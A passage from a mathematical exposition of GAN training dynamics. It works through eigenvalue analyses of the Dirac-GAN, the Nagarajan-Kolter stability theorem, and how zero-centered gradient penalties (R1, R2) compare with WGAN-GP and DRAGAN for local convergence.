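Δ log(1−p) = −Δp/(1−p) − ‖∇log(1−p)‖².

The terms containing Δp are awkward to compute for a deep network. At the best discriminator for a given generator, however, p/(1−p) equals the ratio of the real density to the generated density. The average of Δp/p over real samples then equals the average of Δp/(1−p) over generated samples, and the two cancel. What remains is a penalty that the discriminator's objective loses:

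(σ²/2)·{E[(1−p)²‖∇ₓD‖²] over real samples + E[p²‖∇ₓD‖²] over generated samples}.

Roth and colleagues call the last step heuristic because the cancellation holds only near the best discriminator, while they apply the penalty throughout training. The Dirac-GAN without noise has no best discriminator unless θ = 0. Even so, the penalty reproduces the effect of noise on the eigenvalues exactly. At the equilibrium p is 1/2, so both weights are 1/4 and the penalty is (σ²/4)ψ² to leading order. This is R1 with γ = σ²/2, the same value that instance noise gives.

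Away from the equilibrium, the weights nearly remove the contribution of real samples with p close to 1 and generated samples with p close to 0, which the discriminator confidently classifies correctly. The penalty is therefore weak while the two distributions are easy to tell apart. In the Dirac-GAN, the weights never remove it entirely, because the real point always has p = 1/2.

The generator minimizes the objective without the penalty. Roth and colleagues warn that including the penalty would reward the generator for placing samples where the discriminator is steep, which destabilizes training near convergence.

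They also recommend reducing the noise variance exponentially over the run, from 2 to 0.02 in their default settings. On the Dirac-GAN, this schedule would start at the critical value and end with eigenvalues of about −0.005 ± 0.5i, and the largest stable step would shrink from 4 to 0.04. They advise stopping at a small nonzero variance, which matters here because at zero the eigenvalues would return to the imaginary axis.

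### The Wasserstein GAN

With f(t) = t, the Dirac-GAN objective is ψθ, and the Lipschitz constraint is |ψ| ≤ 1. The discriminator's best slope is 1 when θ is positive and −1 when θ is negative. The objective then equals |θ|, the Wasserstein distance between the two points.

If the discriminator always had this best slope, the generator would move towards the data at constant speed and reach them in finite time. But the best slope jumps from −1 to 1 as θ changes sign, and a discriminator trained by gradient steps cannot jump. Its gradient with respect to ψ is θ, so it learns most slowly when the generator is near the data, which is also when the slope has to reverse.

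Mescheder and colleagues prove by contradiction that training does not converge. If the parameters approached the origin, |ψ| would eventually stay below 1 and the bound would have no effect. Training would then follow the unpenalized dynamics, with eigenvalues ±i, and every simultaneous step would move the parameters away from the origin. They extend the argument to alternating updates with any fixed number of discriminator steps. The matrix for one round of updates has determinant 1, so its eigenvalues cannot both have modulus below 1.

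The bound does prevent divergence. In the differential equation, a generator that starts far away approaches the data with the slope held at 1, then joins the circle of radius 1. If the discriminator takes n small steps for each generator step, the circle becomes an ellipse and the generator swings only 1/√n to either side of the data, or about 0.45 for n = 5. Halving the swing takes four times as many discriminator steps. Extra steps therefore keep the generator closer to the data but don't make it converge.

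With a zero-centered penalty, Wasserstein training does converge on this example. The Jacobian is the same as before with f'(0) = 1, and its eigenvalues have negative real parts for every γ > 0. *Local Stability and Performance of Simple Gradient Penalty μ-Wasserstein GAN* (Kim, Park and Hwang, 2018) proves a more general version in which the sample points for the penalty can follow almost any distribution. A linear discriminator has the same slope everywhere, so only the total weight of the penalty affects the eigenvalues.

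### WGAN-GP

In the Dirac-GAN, the WGAN-GP penalty with target slope g₀ is (γ/2)(|ψ| − g₀)². The default settings of Gulrajani and colleagues correspond to γ = 20 and g₀ = 1.

Multiplying out the square gives ψ² − 2g₀|ψ| + g₀². The first term is the zero-centered penalty, and the last is a constant. The middle term has a kink at ψ = 0, where the derivative of |ψ| jumps from −1 to 1. Kim and colleagues trace the failure of WGAN-GP on this example to that undefined derivative. The vector field is

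v(θ,ψ) = (−ψ, θ − γψ + γg₀·sign(ψ)).

Near the equilibrium, the second component is close to γg₀ when ψ is slightly positive and close to −γg₀ when ψ is slightly negative. The field is therefore discontinuous at the equilibrium, so it has no Jacobian there and the linearization theorems do not apply.

The discontinuity also rules out convergence directly. One simultaneous step changes the slope by

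h·|θ − γψ + γg₀·sign(ψ)|,

which tends to hγg₀ as θ and ψ tend to zero. A convergent sequence must have steps that shrink to zero, so these parameters cannot converge to the equilibrium. Mescheder and colleagues argue in this way, although their printed limit, h·g₀, omits the factor γ. At the default settings and h = 0.01, the slope moves by about 0.2 at every step close to the equilibrium.

Smaller steps do not cure the problem, because the differential equation fails too. Along its trajectories,

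d(θ² + ψ²)/dt = −2γ|ψ|(|ψ| − g₀).

The distance from the equilibrium grows whenever the size of the slope is between 0 and g₀. In the analogy of the weight on a spring, the penalty adds both friction and a constant push of strength γg₀ in the direction of motion, and near the equilibrium the push is stronger.

The generator's long-run behavior depends on γ. While |θ| is less than γg₀, the field moves the slope away from zero on both sides, so the slope cannot change sign. A generator that crosses the data must therefore travel at least γg₀ beyond them before the slope can change sign and reverse its direction. For γ = 1 and g₀ = 1, solving the equation on each side of ψ = 0 shows that the generator can oscillate indefinitely, reaching about 1.4 on either side of the data. Once γ reaches 2, the damping is too strong for an oscillation. At the default γ = 20, a generator that starts at θ =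 1 with a small positive slope passes through the data and slowly approaches θ = −20 as the slope approaches zero.

Such a distant resting point is an artefact of the one-dimensional input. With two or more input dimensions, the discriminator's gradient can reverse by rotating, with its length staying near g₀, instead of passing through zero. The discontinuity at zero gradient remains in any number of dimensions.

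### DRAGAN and one-sided penalties

Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues (*On Convergence and Stability of GANs*, 2017) proposed DRAGAN, which combines the standard loss with a nonzero-target penalty. They evaluate the penalty at real samples with a little noise added, and usually set the target to 1. They were concerned about mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of sample. When this happened, they had observed, the discriminator often became very steep around some real samples.

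Kodali and colleagues first tried a zero-centered penalty and found that it improved stability. They moved away from it because, when too strong, it could make the discriminator give similar scores to a real sample and its noisy neighbours. Such a flat discriminator gives the generator little guidance toward the data. The Dirac-GAN, however, needs a flat discriminator at the equilibrium. The two analyses address different problems, and Kodali and colleagues explicitly leave cycling to later work.

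The Dirac-GAN's discriminator has the same slope everywhere, so DRAGAN's penalty is again (γ/2)(|ψ| − g₀)². The standard loss changes the coupling between the networks to f'(ψθ), but the discontinuity at ψ = 0 remains. Near the equilibrium, the size of the steps in ψ again approaches hγg₀.

A one-sided penalty avoids the discontinuity. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) recommends max(0, ‖∇ₓD‖ − 1)², which penalizes only slopes above 1 and proved less sensitive to the penalty weight than the two-sided version. Gulrajani and colleagues had found the two-sided version slightly better in early tests. For the Dirac-GAN, the one-sided penalty is zero when |ψ| < 1, so the Jacobian exists but equals that of the unpenalized Wasserstein GAN, with eigenvalues ±i. The penalty keeps the parameters from spiralling outwards indefinitely but does not make them converge.

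### How far the negative results reach

Mescheder and colleagues limit their negative results for the Wasserstein GAN and WGAN-GP to training with a fixed step size and a fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update. They suggest that either method might converge if the discriminator were kept exactly optimal or learned on a much faster timescale than the generator. They acknowledge that WGAN-GP works well on images.

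The suggestion is plausible for the Wasserstein GAN, since the generator's oscillations shrink as the discriminator gets faster. The step size would also have to shrink, because even with a perfect discriminator, a generator that moves by a fixed h keeps jumping from one side of the data to the other.

WGAN-GP is harder to fix on this example. When θ is slightly negative, the discriminator's best slope is close to −g₀, but a slope close to g₀ is a local maximum of its penalized objective. If the discriminator is near that local maximum, small gradient steps keep it there, no matter how many it takes. It would have to jump to the other maximum to stay optimal.

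| Remedy | Effect on J at the equilibrium | Convergence on the Dirac-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| R1 or R2 | Adds −γ to the discriminator's entry | Yes, for small steps |
| Instance noise, standard loss | Adds −σ²/2 to the same entry | Yes, for small steps |
| Penalty of Roth and colleagues, standard loss | Adds −σ²/2 to the same entry | Yes, for small steps |
| Wasserstein loss with bounded slope | No damping, eigenvalues ±i | No |
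| Wasserstein loss with R1 or R2 | Adds −γ to the discriminator's entry | Yes, for small steps |
| Wasserstein loss with one-sided penalty | No damping, eigenvalues ±i | No |
| WGAN-GP | J does not exist | No |
| DRAGAN | J does not exist | No |

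## When training without a penalty is locally stable

In the Dirac-GAN, the only data point scores 0 regardless of the discriminator's slope, so the loss never pushes the slope back to zero. This problem does not arise with more varied data. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that training without a penalty is locally exponentially stable under four assumptions. In that case, the damping comes from the curvature f''(0) of the loss function.

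### Why stability was in doubt

Stability would be easy to prove if the objective were strictly convex in the generator's parameters and strictly concave in the discriminator's, since J would then be Hurwitz whatever the coupling. Nagarajan and Kolter show that GANs lack this structure even when both networks are linear. Take one-dimensional data, the generator G(z) = θ₁z + θ₂ and the discriminator D(x) = ψ₁x + ψ₂. The objective is

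L = E[f(ψ₁(θ₁z + θ₂) + ψ₂)] + E[f(−ψ₁x − ψ₂)].

With ψ fixed, the argument of f is linear in θ. Since f is concave, L is therefore concave in θ, and by the same argument in ψ. Concavity in ψ helps the discriminator, which maximizes L, but the generator minimizes L over θ, and a concave function has no minimum for it to converge to.

The problem persists arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. For the standard loss, the second derivative of L with respect to θ₂ is about −ψ₁²/4 near the equilibrium, which is negative whenever the slope ψ₁ is nonzero. Nagarajan and Kolter find similar behavior for polynomial networks, and for the Wasserstein loss in part of the parameter space.

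Stability was also in doubt because the generator's own objective is flat at the equilibrium, so it does not pull the generator back toward it. Nagarajan and Kolter noted in a talk on their paper that other stability proofs of the time required the discriminator's updates to dominate the generator's. Their theorem instead gives the two networks equal weight.

The expression −ψ₁²/4 shrinks with the square of the distance from the equilibrium, so it contributes nothing to J, and the linear terms can outweigh it. This suggests why a proof is possible.

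### The four assumptions

The assumptions apply to the equilibrium in question and to all other equilibria close to it.

**The generator matches the data.** The generated distribution equals the real one, and D is 0 wherever data can occur (the distribution's support). Nagarajan and Kolter also assume that there are no other kinds of equilibrium nearby. The discriminator must therefore update in response to any slightly wrong generator, and the generator must update in response to any nearby discriminator that is not 0 on the data. Bad equilibria may still exist farther away.

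**The loss has slope and curvature at 0**, so f'(0) ≠ 0 and f''(0) < 0. The standard GAN loss satisfies both conditions, but the Wasserstein loss violates the second because it is linear, which makes f''(0) = 0.

**Curvature vanishes only along equivalent equilibria.** Two functions measure how far the networks are from equilibrium. For the discriminator it is E[D(x)²] over real data. For the generator it is

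‖E[∇ψD(x)] − E[∇ψD(G(z))]‖²,

evaluated at the equilibrium discriminator. Up to the factor f'(0)², this is the squared length of the discriminator's gradient, so it is zero when the discriminator has nothing to learn from the generator's samples. In every direction, each function must either curve upwards or stay exactly constant for some distance. At the origin, for example, x² + x²y² passes this test because it is constant along the y-axis and curves in every other direction. The function x² + y⁴ fails, because it rises along the y-axis but has no second derivative there. A discriminator of the form D(x) = ψ³x fails in the same way. On a conference poster, Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that training without this strong curvature would still be stable but would converge more slowly.

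**Nearby generators keep the support of the data.** If the generator's parameters change slightly, its samples must still cover exactly the same set as the real data. This is plausible when the data fill the whole space, as Gaussian data do. When the data occupy a limited region, the condition usually fails, because a small change in the generator moves or stretches the region its samples cover.

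For such cases, Nagarajan and Kolter offer a weaker version of the support assumption that restricts the discriminator instead. The equilibrium discriminator must give a score of 0 to samples from all nearby generators. Any small change to ψ that keeps the scores of real data at 0 must also keep the scores of those generated samples at 0. Mescheder and colleagues consider these conditions hard to satisfy in practice without knowing the support in advance.

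### Deriving the Jacobian

Two matrices describe the networks at the equilibrium:

K_DD = E[∇ψD(x) ∇ψD(x)ᵀ] over real data,

K_DG = the derivative of E[∇ψD(G(z))] with respect to θ, with the function ∇ψD held fixed.

K_DD measures how strongly the discriminator's parameters affect the scores of real data. If ψ changes by a small amount δ, the average squared change in score is δᵀK_DDδ. K_DG measures how strongly a change in the generator affects the discriminator's gradient. It has one row per discriminator parameter and one column per generator parameter.

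The discriminator's gradient is

∇ψL = E[f'(D)∇ψD] over generated data − E[f'(−D)∇ψD] over real data.

Differentiating with respect to ψ produces terms with f'' and terms with f' that contain the second derivatives of D. At the equilibrium, D is 0 and both averages run over the same distribution, so the f' terms cancel and the f'' terms sum to 2f''(0)K_DD. Differentiating with respect to θ affects only the average over generated data and gives f'(0)K_DG.

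The generator's block of the Jacobian is zero because the generator's objective is flat when the discriminator is at equilibrium. This requires the support assumption or its weaker version. Without either, a discriminator that is 0 on the data could be nonzero just outside the support.

With the generator first, the Jacobian is therefore

```
J = (     0        −f'(0)K_DGᵀ  )
    ( f'(0)K_DG    2f''(0)K_DD  )
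```

Nagarajan and Kolter also prove a version of the result for generators that cannot reproduce the data exactly. The two averages are then over different distributions, so the terms with second derivatives of D no longer cancel. To remove these terms, Nagarajan and Kolter assume that D is linear in its parameters, D(x) = ψᵀφ(x), where φ is a fixed list of features of the sample. The features could come from a neural network whose earlier layers are held fixed.

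At an equilibrium in this version, the discriminator scores 0 on both real and generated samples, and the generator's average features match those of the data. If φ contains only x and x², a generator that produces a uniform distribution can be at equilibrium with Gaussian data of the same mean and variance. Matching is harder with more features, and with a rich enough φ there may be no equilibrium. The Jacobian changes only in K_DD, which becomes the average of the matrices for real and generated data.

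### Why the eigenvalues have negative real parts

Set B = f'(0)K_DG and Q = −2f''(0)K_DD. The Jacobian then has the form

```
J = ( 0   −Bᵀ )
    ( B   −Q  )
```

The central lemma is that J is Hurwitz if Q is positive definite and B has full column rank, meaning it sends no nonzero vector to zero. Full column rank requires the discriminator to have at least as many parameters as the generator, not counting parameter directions along which nothing changes.

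Mescheder and colleagues give a short proof. Let μ be an eigenvalue and let its eigenvector, scaled to length 1, have a generator part g and a discriminator part d. Both may be complex. Then

−Bᵀd = μg and Bg − Qd = μd.

Multiply the first equation by g† and the second by d†, where † denotes the conjugate transpose, and add them. The left side contains d†Bg minus its own complex conjugate, which is purely imaginary. The right side is μ, because the eigenvector has length 1. Taking real parts gives

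Re μ = −d†Qd.

Since Q is positive definite, this is negative unless d = 0. If d were 0, the second equation would reduce to Bg = 0, and g would also be 0 because B has full column rank. An eigenvector cannot be zero, so d ≠ 0 and Re μ < 0.

The discriminator's damping therefore also affects the generator through the coupling. As in the Dirac-GAN with a penalty, the linearized system's squared distance from equilibrium decreases except at instants when the discriminator's deviation is zero.

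The imaginary parts of the same two equations show how the deviation divides between the networks. If μ is not real, g and d have equal length, so ‖d‖² = 1/2. Writing λmin and λmax for the smallest and largest eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix, we get

Re μ ≤ −λmin(Q)/2 if μ is not real.

For real eigenvalues, Nagarajan and Kolter prove the bound

μ ≤ −λmin(Q)λmin(BᵀB) / (λmax(Q)λmin(Q) + λmin(BᵀB)).

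The Dirac-GAN with a penalty has the same matrix form, with Q = γ and B = f'(0), which makes it a test case for the bounds. The bound for complex eigenvalues is exact in this case. For γ = 10, the bound for real eigenvalues is −0.02494, and the eigenvalue closer to zero is −0.02506. A large λmax(Q) weakens the bound, which is consistent with the slow convergence that an overly strong penalty causes.

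For the standard loss, Q is K_DD/2, so complex eigenvalues have real parts of at most −λmin(K_DD)/4. In a large network, some combinations of parameters may hardly affect the scores, so λmin(K_DD) may be tiny. The theorem still guarantees exponential convergence, but perhaps at a rate too slow to be useful.

Mescheder and colleagues add that every eigenvalue's imaginary part is at most √λmax(BᵀB) in absolute value. So if an eigenvalue's real part is much smaller in absolute value than its imaginary part, the largest stable step size for that eigenvalue is at least about λmin(Q)/λmax(BᵀB).

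### Surfaces of equilibria

Neural networks rarely have isolated equilibria, because many parameter settings describe the same function. Moving between these settings doesn't change the function, so J has zero eigenvalues and the ordinary linearization theorem does not apply. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore prove convergence to the set of equilibria instead of to a particular point.

If K_DD sends a direction u to zero, then by the curvature assumption the discriminator can move some distance along u while its scores on the data stay at 0. If K_DG sends a direction v to zero, moving the generator along v leaves the discriminator's gradient at zero, so the new point is also an equilibrium. The generator still matches the data there, because it does so at every nearby equilibrium.

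The proof removes these flat directions and applies the lemma to the remaining directions. This works only if uᵀK_DG = 0 for every flat direction u of the discriminator, meaning that u is not coupled to the generator. The support assumption ensures this, because moving along u does not change the discriminator's score anywhere on the support, and nearby generators produce samples only there.

Although the distance from the surface shrinks, the parameters might slide along the surface and leave the region where the linear approximation is good. Nagarajan and Kolter rule this out by noting that the sliding speed is at most a constant c times the distance from the surface. If that distance shrinks like e^(−rt), the total slide is at most c/r times the starting distance. Parameters that start close enough therefore stay in the region and converge to a point on the surface that depends on where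 they started. Mescheder and colleagues prove the same for discrete steps by summing a geometric series instead of integrating the speed.

The curvature assumption describes equivalent equilibria that lie along straight lines, but they often lie on curved surfaces, as in an example from Nagarajan and Kolter's appendix. The data are Gaussian with covariance Σ, the generator is G(z) = Az + b with standard Gaussian noise, and the discriminator is quadratic. The equilibrium A = Σ^(1/2) is isolated only in one dimension, although the appendix states that it is isolated in any number of dimensions. In two or more dimensions, rotating the noise does not change its distribution, so A and AR generate the same distribution for every rotation R.

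These equivalent matrices form a curved surface. A straight line tangent to the surface departs from it at second order, so the curvature assumption fails as stated. The stability result still holds because we can choose curved coordinates in which the surface is flat. Mescheder and colleagues use this method and show that such a change of coordinates does not change the eigenvalues at the equilibrium.

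The theorem applies to the differential equation, with exact averages over the data. It also holds for discrete updates with exact gradients if the constant step size is small enough. For noisy gradients from small batches, Nagarajan and Kolter rely on stochastic approximation, a theory of noisy updates whose step sizes shrink over time. The theorem does not show that a given pair of networks has an equilibrium satisfying the assumptions.

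### Uniform data and a quadratic discriminator

Nagarajan and Kolter illustrate the theorem with a system that has one parameter per network. The data and the noise are both uniform on [−1, 1], the generator is G(z) = az, and the discriminator is D(x) = wx². The generator has to learn the width of the interval. If its samples are too spread out, the discriminator raises w, so that scores increase with distance from the center, and this drives a down. The equilibrium is a = 1 and w = 0.

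The support changes with a, so this example needs the weaker support assumption. That assumption holds because D is 0 everywhere when w = 0, and any other w changes the scores of both real and generated samples. A linear discriminator D(x) = ψx would also satisfy it, but the theorem would not apply because all the intervals [−a, a] have mean 0, so the discriminator could not distinguish them and every width would be an equilibrium.

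To find the Jacobian, we need only two averages. The derivative of D with respect to w is x², so K_DD = E[x⁴] = 1/5. The average of x² over generated samples is a²/3, and its derivative at a = 1 is K_DG = 2/3. For the standard loss this gives

```
J = (  0    −1/3 )
    ( 1/3   −0.1 )
```

The eigenvalues are −0.05 ± 0.33i, and simultaneous gradient descent converges locally for h < 0.9.

With the Wasserstein loss the damping entry, −0.1, becomes zero and the coupling doubles, so the eigenvalues are ±0.67i. The linearization cannot decide what happens then, but the full equations can:

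da/dt = −2wa/3 and dw/dt = (a² − 1)/3.

In continuous time, training conserves the quantity w² + a²/2 − log a, whose level curves are closed loops around the equilibrium, so the parameters circle it forever. With simultaneous gradient steps, they move away from it. Nagarajan and Kolter use symmetry to prove that such loops exist for Gaussian data. After the parameters cross the line w = 0, they follow the mirror image of their earlier path until they return to the start.

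Stability under the standard loss depends heavily on how spread out the data are. If the data are uniform on [−s, s] and the noise is still uniform on [−1, 1], the equilibrium moves to a = s, with K_DD = s⁴/5 and K_DG = 2s/3. The real part of the eigenvalues becomes −s⁴/20, the coupling is s/3, and the largest stable step is 0.9s². Narrowing the data therefore weakens the damping much faster than the coupling.

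| Loss and data | Eigenvalues | Largest stable step | Steps per tenfold reduction at the best step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, [−1, 1] | −0.05 ± 0.33i | 0.9 | about 200 |
| Standard, [−0.5, 0.5] | −0.003 ± 0.17i | 0.225 | about 13,000 |
| Standard, [−0.1, 0.1] | −0.000005 ± 0.033i | 0.009 | about 205 million |
| Wasserstein, [−1, 1] | ±0.67i | none | distance grows |

With the standard loss, the theorem holds for all three intervals, but convergence on the narrowest one is too slow to observe in an ordinary training run. Multiplying the data by 10 fixes this example by restoring the original interval. Rescaling helps less with data such as images, which may vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others, with the narrow directions changing from one image to the next.

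### The Dirac-GAN and the support assumption

For the Dirac-GAN, the derivative of D with respect to ψ is x. The only data point is 0, so the average square of this derivative on the data is K_DD = 0. At the generated point, x = θ, and the derivative of θ with respect to itself gives K_DG = 1. The general formula therefore gives coupling without damping, as the calculation by hand did.

Mescheder and colleagues point out that this does not contradict the theorem, because the Dirac-GAN violates the support assumption. The supports of the data and the generator are {0} and {θ}, which are disjoint unless θ = 0.

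The weaker version fails too. The equilibrium discriminator is 0 everywhere, as required, and changing ψ leaves the score of the real point at 0. But a nonzero ψ gives the generated point the score ψθ, which is nonzero for every θ ≠ 0. Changing ψ therefore does not lead to other equilibria, even though the score on the data stays the same. An earlier version of the paper lacked the condition that excludes this case, and Nagarajan and Kolter credit Mescheder with finding the gap and the example.

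The weaker assumption allows some data distributions concentrated at a point. For example, the same point data satisfy it with the discriminator D(x) = ψeˣ, because any nonzero ψ changes the scores of both the real and generated points. Here K_DD and K_DG are both 1, which gives the stable eigenvalues found earlier for this discriminator.

Spreading out the data also restores stability with a linear discriminator. Suppose the data are uniform on [−s, s], the generator is G(z) = θ + sz with z uniform on [−1, 1], and D(x) = ψx. The generator already has the right width and has to learn only the position. K_DG is still 1, but K_DD is s²/3, so the discriminator's entry in the Jacobian is −s²/6. This has the same effect on the eigenvalues as a zero-centered penalty with γ = s²/6 in the original Dirac-GAN.

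For s = 1, the eigenvalues are −0.083 ± 0.49i, and training is stable for step sizes below 0.67. For s = 0.1, they are −0.0008 ± 0.5i, and the limit falls to 0.0067. As s tends to zero, the damping disappears while the coupling stays the same, and the system becomes the Dirac-GAN.

The stability that holds in theory is therefore lost gradually as the data become more concentrated. Mescheder and colleagues expect the same in higher dimensions, with eigenvalues very close to the imaginary axis when the data have a density but lie close to a lower-dimensional surface. Natural images may be distributed this way, or they may lie exactly on such a surface, in which case the theorem's support assumption generally fails.

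## Why zero-centered penalties give stability for data on thin sets

Most combinations of pixel values look like noise, so researchers commonly assume that images occupy only a thin part of the space of all combinations. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) describes image data as often concentrated near "a tiny, low-dimensional manifold", where a manifold is a curve, a surface or their counterpart in more dimensions. If the data lie exactly on such a manifold, the unpenalized loss does not restrain discriminator slopes that point off it, but zero-centered penalties do. Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with these penalties converges locally even if small changes to the generator move its samples off the manifold.

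### A line segment in the plane

Suppose the real data are uniform on the segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). The generator outputs (θ₁ + z, θ₂) with z uniform on [−1, 1], so its distribution already has the right shape and it only has to learn the position. The discriminator is D(x) = ψ₁x₁ + ψ₂x₂.

The Jacobian splits into two independent 2×2 blocks. Along the segment, the pair (θ₁, ψ₁) is the earlier example of uniform data with a linear discriminator, with eigenvalues −0.083 ± 0.49i. Across the segment, the pair (θ₂, ψ₂) is a Dirac-GAN with eigenvalues ±0.5i, because every real sample has x₂ = 0 and so ψ₂ does not affect any real score. The generator therefore converges to the right position along the segment but keeps oscillating across it, and finite steps make the oscillation grow.

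The gradient of this discriminator is (ψ₁, ψ₂) at every point, so R1 equals (γ/2)(ψ₁² + ψ₂²) and adds the same damping to both parameters. With γ = 0.2, the eigenvalues become −0.18 ± 0.47i along the segment and −0.1 ± 0.49i across it.

### The penalty's contribution to the Jacobian

R1 is (γ/2)·E[‖∇ₓD(x)‖²] over real samples, and R2 is the same average over generated samples. Differentiating R1 with respect to ψ gives γE[(∇ψ∇ₓD)∇ₓD]. The matrix ∇ψ∇ₓD has one row per discriminator parameter and one column per input coordinate, and it measures how the parameters affect the slope. A further differentiation produces one term with the square of this matrix and another that contains ∇ₓD itself. At the equilibrium ∇ₓD is zero on the data, so only the squared term remains:

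L_DD = γ·E[(∇ψ∇ₓD)(∇ψ∇ₓD)ᵀ].

The discriminator's objective loses the penalty, so L_DD enters the Jacobian with a minus sign:

```
J = (     0            −f'(0)K_DGᵀ      )
    ( f'(0)K_DG    2f''(0)K_DD − L_DD   )
```

Mescheder and colleagues include the factor 2f''(0) in K_DD and write the block as K_DD − L_DD.

For a small change δ in ψ, δᵀL_DDδ is γ times the average squared change in the slopes on the data, just as δᵀK_DDδ is the average squared change in the scores. With the penalty, a direction in parameter space is undamped only if moving along it changes neither the scores nor the slopes on the data. In the segment example, changing ψ₂ changes the slopes but not the scores.

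R2 gives the same matrix, because the generated and real samples have the same distribution at the equilibrium. Unlike R1, R2 also depends on θ, so it could change the coupling between the networks. But every term in the relevant mixed derivative contains ∇ₓD or second derivatives of D in x. These are zero if D is 0 throughout a neighborhood of the data, so R2 then leaves the off-diagonal blocks unchanged. Using R1 and R2 together with the same γ doubles L_DD.

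It is no coincidence that the penalty damps the directions that cause oscillation. By the chain rule,

K_DG = E[(∇ψ∇ₓD)(∇θG)].

The coupling between a discriminator change δ and a generator change w is the average, over samples, of the change in slope under δ multiplied by the movement of the sample under w. A discriminator change can therefore affect the generator only if it changes the slope at some of the data, and L_DD damps all such changes. K_DD does not damp all of them, because a discriminator can change the slope at a sample without changing the sample's score.

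### Theorem 4.1

Mescheder and colleagues' main convergence result, theorem 4.1, rests on three assumptions about the equilibrium (θ*,ψ*).

Assumption I is that the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and that D is 0 in some neighborhood of the data's support. Assumption II is the same condition on the loss as in the unpenalized theorem, that f'(0) ≠ 0 and f''(0) < 0.

Assumption III concerns the sets of equivalent equilibria. Let M_G contain the generator parameters that reproduce the data distribution, and let M_D contain the discriminator parameters for which

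h(ψ) = E[D(x)² + ‖∇ₓD(x)‖²]

is zero, with the average over real data. For these discriminators both the score and the slope are zero at every real sample. Near the equilibrium, M_G and M_D must be smooth surfaces, and h must curve upwards in every direction that leaves M_D. The discriminator must also be able to detect wrong generators. To express this, the theorem uses the average g(θ) = E[∇ψD(G(z))], with D fixed at its equilibrium, and requires g to have a nonzero derivative in every direction that leaves M_G.

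Under these assumptions, simultaneous and alternating gradient descent with R1 or R2 converge to M_G × M_D at least exponentially fast from all starting points close enough to (θ*,ψ*), if the step size is small enough. Unlike the main version of Nagarajan and Kolter's result, the theorem does not require nearby generators to have the same support as the data.

The first step of the proof is to check that every point of M_G × M_D is an equilibrium. The generator's gradient contains ∇ₓD as a factor, which is zero on the data. The discriminator's gradient is a difference between averages over generated and real samples, which cancel because the two distributions are the same. The gradient of the penalty also contains ∇ₓD, so it vanishes too.

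Next, Mescheder and colleagues choose coordinates in which M_G and M_D are flat, and drop the directions that run along them. They need to show that the remaining Jacobian satisfies the conditions of the block-matrix lemma. Its damping matrix is Q = −2f''(0)K_DD + L_DD. Neither term can be negative in any direction, so δᵀQδ can be zero only if both terms vanish along δ. The second derivative of h along δ, which is 2δᵀ(K_DD + L_DD/γ)δ, would then also be zero. The curvature assumption rules this out for every δ that is not tangent to M_D, so Q is positive definite on the remaining directions.

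The lemma also requires K_DG to have full column rank, meaning that it sends no remaining generator direction to zero. The detection assumption ensures this. Dropping the discriminator directions along M_D removes none of the coupling, because those directions leave the slopes on the data at zero and so, by the chain-rule formula, have no coupling to the generator. By the lemma, every remaining eigenvalue then has negative real part. With small steps, training therefore converges to the surface of equilibria, with the same limit on sliding along the surface as in the unpenalized case.

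Huang and colleagues extended the theorem to the relativistic loss. Mescheder and colleagues extended it to the penalty of Roth and colleagues. In that penalty, only the weights' values at a score of 0 matter.

### Wasserstein losses and other penalty points

With f(t) = t, the term 2f''(0)K_DD is zero, so L_DD has to provide all the damping. Mescheder and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if h contains only the squared slope. M_D then consists of all discriminators with zero slope on the data, whatever their scores. This suits the Wasserstein objective, which does not change when D increases by a constant. If the data form separate clusters, the scores can settle at a different constant on each.

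Kim and colleagues let the penalty points follow almost any distribution, carry weights, and depend on both networks. Their theorem for the Wasserstein loss gives the same form of Jacobian, with the average in L_DD taken over those points. They require that, as the networks approach equilibrium, the points approach a set that covers the whole support of the data. A weaker version requires only that the average over the points make L_DD positive definite. In both versions, when the networks are near equilibrium, all the points must lie where the equilibrium discriminator has zero slope.

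This last condition can fail at the points WGAN-GP penalizes, which lie on lines between real and generated samples. If the data lie on a circle, for example, many of these points fall inside it, where the equilibrium discriminator need not be flat. R1 avoids this problem because it penalizes the gradient at real data points, which satisfy the condition automatically.

### Limits on rotation and speed

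The imaginary part of every eigenvalue, which governs rotation, is still at most f'(0)√λmax(K_DGᵀK_DG). Mescheder and colleagues point out that this bound does not depend on the diagonal blocks of J, so no choice of γ can raise it. For complex eigenvalues, the real part is at most −λmin(Q)/2, and L_DD can only increase λmin(Q), which strengthens the guaranteed attraction to the equilibrium.

The guarantee for real eigenvalues does not improve in the same way. If γ is large, some eigenvalues are close to those of −L_DD and become more negative in proportion to γ. Others are close to the eigenvalues of −f'(0)²K_DGᵀQ⁻¹K_DG, whose magnitudes shrink roughly as 1/γ. These slow eigenvalues correspond mainly to directions in the generator's parameters. Too strong a penalty therefore slows convergence in general networks, as it does in the Dirac-GAN, but each direction has its own critical value of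 γ.

### The quadratic example with a penalty

The earlier example with uniform data on [−s, s], the generator G(z) = az and the discriminator D(x) = wx² became almost unusable for narrow data. The slope of this discriminator is 2wx. Its derivative with respect to w is 2x, so

L_DD = 4γE[x²] = 4γs²/3.

For the standard loss, the Jacobian at the equilibrium a = s, w = 0 is

```
J = (  0            −s/3         )
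    ( s/3    −s⁴/10 − 4γs²/3     )
```

For s = 0.1 and γ = 1, the damping entry is about −0.01334, of which the curvature of the loss contributes only 0.00001. The penalty moves the real part of the eigenvalues from −0.000005 to −0.0067 and raises the largest stable step size from 0.009 to about 12.

| Data | γ | Eigenvalues | Largest stable step | Steps per tenfold reduction at the best step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
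| [−0.1, 0.1] | 0 | −0.000005 ± 0.033i | 0.009 | about 205 million |
| [−0.1, 0.1] | 1 | −0.0067 ± 0.033i | 12 | about 113 |
| [−0.1, 0.1] | 5 | −0.033 and −0.034 | 59 | under 1 |
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 1 | −0.14 and −0.20 | 9.9 | about 1.4 |
| [−1, 1] | 1 | −0.082 and −1.35 | 1.5 | about 19 |

The step size limit is as high as 12 because the gradients in this system are tiny. This limit comes from the linearization, so it applies only close to the equilibrium.

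As long as the eigenvalues are complex, the largest stable step is 12γ + 0.9s². With a penalty, it stays near 12γ as the data become narrower, instead of shrinking to zero. The number of steps needed for a tenfold reduction still grows, roughly as 1.15/(γs)². For s = 0.01 and γ = 1, this is about 11,500 steps, compared with about 200 trillion without a penalty.

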